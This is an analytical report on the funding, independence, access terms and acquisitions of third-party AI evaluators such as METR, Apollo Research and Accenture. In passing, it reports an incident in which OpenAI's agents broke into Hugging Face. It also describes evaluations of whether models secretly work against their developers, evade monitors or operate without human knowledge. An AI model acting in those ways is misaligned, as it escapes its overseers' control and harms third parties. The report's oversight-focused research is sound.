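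Even disclosed funding can be hard to classify. The EU's AI Office is a government body, but philanthropic money funds some of the evaluation work done for it. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, gave $200,000 to Apart Research, which was running a six-month task force to test AI models for manipulation on the office's behalf. Founders Pledge also funded FAR.AI's work on manipulation for a consortium serving the same office. A survey that classified these evaluations by who commissioned them would list them under government, while one that classified them by who paid would list at least part of the cost under philanthropy.

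Free access to models and computers is even easier to overlook, because a funding survey may count only cash. METR uses such access, as do many researchers with much less money. Among the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, six ran tests designed by African teams, and four of the six relied on credits from AI companies. One of the four, Uhura, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on science questions and common misconceptions in six African languages. OpenAI gave the project free credits and employed several of its co-authors. Another of the four, IrokoBench, had five short-term sources of support, including the model developers OpenAI, Google and Cohere.

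### What outsiders test and developers do not

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveys evaluations of effects such as bias, loss of privacy and pollution, rather than the dangerous abilities that take up much of the system cards for frontier models. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, including peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers reporting on their own models, and 20 from developers reporting on both their own and others' models.

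Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 meant the report contained nothing on the topic, and a 3 meant it had enough detail for a reader to understand the result. The last column of the table counts third-party results, with a separate entry for each model a source tested.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
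| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

Third parties did most to fill the gaps on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which anyone can test by sending prompts to a public model. They reported nothing about the people who label training data or moderate content, because only the developer knows who those people are and how it treats them. Outsiders can estimate energy use, but they need to know how much computing a model used and where. One developer told the interviewers that some computing suppliers won't even give the postcode of a data centre. More evaluators would do little to fill these gaps unless developers disclosed more.

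Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. This comparison overstates the gap, because a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out, while a third-party source was scored only on the topics it covered. Reuel and colleagues also limited their search for third-party papers to peer-reviewed work, which is likely to be more detailed than average. Counting only the topics on which a release report contained something raises the developers' average to about 1.7, according to a calculation from the study's figures, which is still well below 2.64. The annotators judged only how fully each evaluation was described, so the scores don't measure its quality.

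There were many third parties, but they tended to study the same topics. Just over half of their 2,719 results concerned sensitive content. By the effective-number calculation, their work was as concentrated as if they had divided it equally among about three of the seven topics. They also favoured well-known models, reporting 134 results on sensitive content for Alibaba's models and one for Ant Group's. These researchers chose what to study, so they could be independent of developers and still neglect the same areas. One interviewee thought that sensitive content attracted attention because it is easier to define and measure than the other topics.

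The study barely overlaps with the mapping of system cards. Reuel and colleagues looked at the evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute carried out with developers, but excluded them because those evaluations dealt with other risks, such as biological weapons. The researchers also did not record who funded the third parties.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models to find out why developers report so little. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another said that companies leave out environmental effects to avoid looking bad. Ten people can't represent the whole industry, and few responses came from outside Europe and North America.

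### Who designs the tests and who runs them

To apply their framework to Africa, Adan and colleagues searched public documents from late 2022 to the end of 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded who controlled each project's design and resources, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the resources in only two. Two of the eight were reviews that ran no models. Money for hardware was not always the obstacle. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. Free computing would not have made the hospitals evaluators, because they were short of specialist staff and had no say over the research.

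To find out whether this pattern was limited to poorer countries, Adan and colleagues also coded each government institute's role in three joint tests by the international network. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work and ran the tests. In both 2025 exercises, Singapore and Britain ran the main tests. Australia ran its own additional tests in both, as did Japan in the first and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in the second. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three.

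Canada's role resembled Kenya's even though Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain the roles. The Canadian institute translated prompts, checked results and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. It may have preferred that work, or the organisers may have offered it nothing else. Either way, a report by nine or ten institutes may look like nine or ten separate checks, even though two institutes produced most of the results.

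The scoring tools that the institutes shared were not always reliable. AI models scored many of the answers, and people checked the scores. In the last exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the tools worked least well for languages whose speakers had little control over them. The previous exercise fits this pattern less well. Its highest rate of disagreement, 18.9 per cent, was for Japanese, and Japan had helped to lead that exercise, though Singapore had built the scoring tool.

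These findings depend on what the institutes wrote down. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records that Adan and colleagues compiled are blank. The later reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Similarly, the twelve African projects are those with enough public information to study, so private tests by a company or ministry would not be included.

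### Pressure inside red teams

Managers can influence the results of tests that their organisation formally controls. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. Two interviews were pilots. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two had worked on government projects, and two worked for independent red-teaming firms.

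Red-teaming often began only when the software was finished, and sometimes just before its release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch. The two people from independent firms gave the clearest accounts of the consequences. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. The other had helped break into a weather-prediction system and pause its sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop its attacks, apparently because the defenders could not fix the problem.

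Hiring an outside firm did not prevent this pressure. Managers at the firm who want repeat business may tell their testers to be lenient, even if the client doesn't ask.

Other interviewees gave reasons why testers might miss the same things. One, an outside expert on a government chatbot, worked from a list of four or five thousand forbidden terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. Testers using the same list, however many there were, would miss a harmful answer that contained none of those terms. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so become less creative. The theoretical models explain correlated misses in the same way, but this is one person's impression, and nobody measured how many bugs such testers missed.

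Red teams were also smaller and more junior than the teams whose work they tested. One project had six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers. In another, every red-teamer was a part-time intern. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender first.

The study can't show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social media and personal referrals. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, and all worked in China, where state content rules influence what testers look for. None worked for a specialist non-profit like METR. The interviews do show that pressure can work through hints and staffing decisions, which would not appear in a system card or a list of funders.

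### Whether the number of evaluators is changing

None of these surveys shows whether the number of evaluators is rising or falling. Brundage and colleagues call the field "growing" but give no figures for earlier years. Their estimate of a "handful" in January 2026 and Freedman's of a "few dozen" in September are based on different definitions, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives one total for all 75 system cards, with no breakdown by year.

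Reuel and colleagues give figures over time for what developers report. On the 0 to 3 scale, the average score for reporting on energy use and emissions fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Scores for reporting on bias were more erratic, falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 1.09 in the next quarter, which included only 11 models. Outside evaluation becomes more valuable when developers report less, but it won't necessarily be funded.

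Demand for outside evaluation seems to be increasing. NPR reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third parties, and that executives of six companies had signed a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The new work could all go to existing evaluators, which would increase outside testing without adding organisations. Such promises can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety policy 50 per cent for replication by third parties, because the company promised to publish material about its tests but did not require anyone outside to repeat them.

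Researchers could fairly easily measure how the number of outside evaluators has changed over time, because system cards are dated. They could sort the 519 evaluations by year and count the different outside organisations that appear in each year. They would have to allow for changes in disclosure, since a developer that began to name its existing evaluators would seem to have hired new ones.

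## What evaluators' accounts and contracts disclose

Few of the terms on which outsiders evaluate AI systems are public, and some contracts forbid evaluators to reveal them. But since 2025 several evaluators have published their rules on money and conflicts of interest, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of their agreements with evaluators. Each organisation chose what to publish about itself, so the disclosures are most informative where an evaluator admits something awkward.

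### Donations and free model use

METR's listed donors include several large American foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's rule against gifts from employees of frontier AI companies used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

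In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Contributions to METR in all of 2024 came to $13.6 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Even so, METR can clearly afford to turn down more offers than it could before.

METR gets its free model access as tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using a model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the companies' main product, so an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for much of its work on public models. But companies don't sell access to unreleased models or models without safeguards, so METR depends on developers more for permission to use those models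 than for the value of the tokens.

### Payment from developers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment depends on the results. That rules out paying for favourable results, but the hope of another contract could still influence an assessor.

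OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. These required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and to keep secret the output of unreleased models, their own work product and the contract's terms. An assessor that objected to a restriction therefore couldn't tell the public about it without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though the approval clause did not limit its grounds for refusal. OpenAI also pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it had approved.

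Apollo Research accepts money from developers, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends the practice, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo charges market rates, refuses pay that depends on results, and has rules for when staff must recuse themselves. Its income doesn't depend on a foundation's continuing interest in AI safety, as METR's largely does, but its clients are the companies it evaluates. A field with both kinds of evaluator is less likely to collapse if one source of money ends.

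Secrecy about payment can do harm even when the work is sound. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, but did not mention this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, up from no more than 2 per cent for any earlier model. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had barred the group from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that the group should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-back set, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

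In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent, well below the result OpenAI had reported. The gap had innocent explanations, including a different version of the model, more computing power in OpenAI's test and a revised set of problems. OpenAI's funding evidently hadn't stopped Epoch AI from publishing the lower score. But for six weeks the contract had kept readers, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, from knowing who had paid for the test.

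Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work such as law and finance, has venture funding. Investment lets an evaluator start without a developer's money, but investors expect it to grow, and AI developers are among its most obvious customers. Some investors may also own shares in a developer. These possible incentives don't show that any investor has influenced a score.

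### Accenture's two roles

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Accenture agreed in January to buy Faculty, a British AI company, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty will do the evaluation work, red-teaming Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

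Accenture already did a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Since Accenture is Anthropic's customer as well as its evaluator, it is not strictly a third party.

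The evaluation fee is probably the smaller problem. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing this contract more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing a major donor. But a damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its own clients.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the minimum conditions for an independent embedded evaluator. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on what it finds, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture sells and uses Claude, which appears to break the condition on other business.

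Anthropic said that it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic would bring in other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers.

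Accenture makes the field more diverse, but in this case the gain came with a loss of independence. It doesn't rely on the foundations that support many of the non-profits, and because it sees every day how large companies use AI, it may notice failures that the non-profits would miss.

### METR's ties to Anthropic's circle

Amodei had also named METR as a suitable evaluator, and critics objected that METR was too close to Anthropic. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research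 centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

The financial links are less direct. The charity Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was part of it. The charity's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but points out that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND that the charity had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

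A post by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly 5 million views, made the broader accusation that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose donated stake in Anthropic could be worth more than $7 billion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has said the charity did not receive them.

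If the $10 million from RAND is part of the $71 million that METR announced, it makes up about a seventh of the total. The money links METR to people with a stake in Anthropic, but indirectly, and METR has many other donors. The critics have evidence of connections, but they would need drafts of the report or testimony from inside METR to show that a donor had changed a finding.

METR says it refuses the AI companies' money and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its policy tells staff to describe each potential conflict in full, along with what the person involved contributed to the assessment, and then to ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the result materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies the test to METR and its peers, asking how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and charities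 stood between them and their evaluators.

The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The reviewer would then at least be from outside the field.

Bak-Coleman also traces links among the evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has grown from eight members to twelve. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. People who have worked together and received money from the same donors may share assumptions about which dangers matter, so these links may reduce the field's diversity as well as its independence.

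### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of access.

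An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public. In the top tier, it has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's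 findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. When Anthropic redacts something, METR can say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, provided that it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic may want to see first how SecureBio handles confidential information. But it will decide after reading the review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

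Accenture's position also looks weaker than it first did. In September Anthropic said embedded evaluators, the first of which was Accenture, had access comparable to an employee's. In October it said its partnerships with organisations other than METR were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights.

Even METR's rights depend on Anthropic's consent, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also objects that METR told the press it had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate chosen questions in depth, but they can't watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

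### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Amodei's promise the same day, and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the agreements at length. The table compares them to Anthropic's arrangements with METR and SecureBio.

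| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access like an employee's; no veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited access; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
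| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

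Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and it can accidentally reward bad behaviour. METR may examine saved versions of the model from the chosen run, along with records of what the model did. Goodfire will act more like a contractor, helping to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. This makes it partly responsible for the system it studies.

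Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Its agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

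Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs Apollo can see don't show this, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI can decline, and Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

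The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee may misremember. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in its employees' memories. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps little about what it was.

Apollo's terms are still better than those in the contracts OpenAI described a year earlier, which required evaluators to get approval for any publication and to keep the terms secret. Apollo has published its main conditions and can tell readers when OpenAI withholds something.

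### Short of employee-like access

Critics said the agreements did not keep Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

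OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and in many cases can approve each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI could therefore turn away an individual critic while accepting the organisation.

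Critics objected to the scope as much as to the access. Thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task Amodei had set for embedded evaluators. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR's own proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Calvin and thezvi both thought the projects were a worthwhile first step.

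OpenAI explained the limits by saying that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what it will share, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

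The security concern has some basis. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with a copy of an unreleased model, or the company's internal messages, would be a more attractive target.

However, security can't explain every restriction, because an employee who describes a safety problem to an assessor in OpenAI's offices doesn't expose a model to hackers. The approved list may prevent leaks of trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI choose whose account the assessors hear first.

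### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had allowed METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine its records of the break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

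Korbak said that the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing, in conversation and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Talking to METR "was my job", Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was becoming less able to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and had implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

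OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its fuller statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would not debate the details in public. It also endorsed the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged breach included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

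The public record doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can't disprove an accusation that they say they have never seen in detail. Whichever account is true, employees may become more cautious with evaluators, because they know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact but not exactly what the company allows. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company.

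Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It signed with METR in November, though for less than METR had proposed. Balesni later recalled that in the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, even though Altman had promised them the same access as employees.

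### Days and weeks

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, at first had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

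During site visits, investigators can ask employees what a log entry means or request another file. With fewer visits, the team had to rely more on tools it didn't trust. Days on site are only part of the time an investigation takes, though, and more of them would not have let three people read everything.

Two longer projects, of three weeks each, both found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's. Both projects had a narrower task than the investigation of the break-in, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from the extra time.

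The time an evaluator needs also depends on whether it must design its own tests. Apollo has four months to examine four claims, some of which concern behaviour that models might try to hide. Transluce has six weeks to judge tests that OpenAI has already built and run. Six weeks may be enough to find gaps in a test suite, but it leaves little time to build and try out replacements.

### How dependence can change a finding

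The clearest evidence of influence comes from METR and concerns wording. Early in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

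METR stood by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, so some of this restraint was METR's own choice. A careful editor might also have cut a weak, irrelevant claim. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a greater loss, because an evaluator with inside access to four companies is one of the few bodies that could identify which has the weakest safeguards.

The same need for good relations led METR to let companies leave the project without public notice. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and each then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. A company could withdraw at any time before giving that approval, apparently even after reading its private report. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four named participants withdrew because it disliked its report. Nobody has shown that one did, but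 the arrangement would have allowed the kind of selective disclosure that makes published ratings too favourable.

Developers have also restricted the scope of evaluations, as OpenAI's footnote about METR's assignment confirms. Any effect on the findings is an inference, since METR may discover everything important in the one training run it can examine, or the worst behaviour may have occurred elsewhere. A report with restricted scope can be entirely accurate and still give readers too good an impression of the company, especially if they mistake a report on one training run for one on all of OpenAI's models.

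Lack of time affected the method of the Hugging Face investigation, but it is not known whether it changed the conclusions. Any change would not necessarily have favoured OpenAI, since a hurried investigator can raise a false alarm as well as miss a real problem. A company that sets short deadlines still benefits in one way, because it can dismiss an unwelcome finding as rushed.

Limits on access can prevent evaluators from making a finding at all. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR could report on those answers because Anthropic chose to give them. Evaluators can list the requests that a company refused, but such a list leaves out facts they never knew to ask about.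 Informal contact with employees is very valuable because it can reveal those facts.

Other routes remain theoretical for AI evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor may rely on one company for most of its contracts, own shares in a developer, or hope to work there later. Former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so hiring them may give an evaluator a conflict of interest. Staff movement between companies and evaluators is well documented, but its effect on particular findings is not.

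Fear of losing access to the next model is harder to assess. NPR described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and METR's account of its own restraint suggests the fear is real. Yet METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and got employee-like access in October. It helped expose the scale of the Hugging Face incident in August and signed another agreement with OpenAI in November. By then, both companies had publicly promised to admit outsiders, and dropping the best-known evaluator would have looked bad. A less prominent evaluator has less protection because few people would notice its departure.

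## Acquisitions, closures and new entrants

An evaluator can also lose its independence when its owners sell it. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, larger companies bought, or agreed to buy, at least twelve firms whose work included testing AI systems. Most of these firms sold tests or testing software to businesses that build products on other companies' models, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot.

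| Announced | Firm | Buyer | Kind of buyer | Price, if known | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | SydeLabs | Protect AI | Another AI testing firm | – | Became Protect AI's red-teaming tool |
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Network and security vendor | – | Went into Cisco AI Defense |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Security vendor | Over $500 million, according to press reports | Went into Prisma AIRS, an AI security platform |
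| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | Network and security vendor | $180 million | Became F5's red-teaming and guardrail products |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | Security vendor | About $300 million, according to press reports | Went into Check Point's security platform |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | Security vendor | – | Went into Zscaler's security platform |
| December 2025 | Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat | Business software company owned by IBM | – | Went into Red Hat's AI platform |
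| January 2026 | Faculty | Accenture | Consultancy | – | Will evaluate Anthropic's models |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI developer | – | Stayed open source; OpenAI is also adding it to its own platform |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Software platform for programmers | – | Adds security and compliance features to Anaconda's platform |
| November 2026 | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security vendor | – | Will go into CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |

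The two most recent buyers gave similar reasons for buying. CrowdStrike wants to test AI agents before its customers deploy them, monitor them afterwards and switch them off if necessary (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026). Anaconda wanted security and compliance tools for companies that write software with AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). Palmer, in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026), describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of 2026. Such deals are still a small share of security mergers and acquisitions. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reports 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies of any kind, up from eight in 2024.

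### What a sale changes

When a developer buys a firm that tests its models, the same people may run the same tests as before, but they are now an internal team, and there is one fewer outside evaluator. The firm also has a reason to find fault with the models of the developer's rivals, and those rivals have a reason not to show it anything unreleased. The purchase could reduce diversity if the firm adopts the developer's habits, or increase it if the firm brings the developer's own testers methods they lacked.

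When a security vendor buys a testing firm, the firm usually stays as independent of AI developers as it was. The number of testing teams may not fall either, since the vendor often had none of its own. But the sale can create a different conflict of interest. Vendors such as F5 sell both guardrails, which are software that blocks harmful prompts and answers, and tests that show whether a customer needs them. A test that finds many failures helps sell the guardrails, so the vendor has a reason to exaggerate danger, whereas an evaluator that depends on a developer has a reason to play it down. The vendor also earns its money from private tests for customers and gains little by publishing them.

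It is not always obvious whether a buyer is tied to an AI developer. Red Hat, which bought Chatterbox Labs, sells business software, but its owner, IBM, develops the Granite family of models. Chatterbox Labs now belongs to the same group as a developer whose models its software can test.

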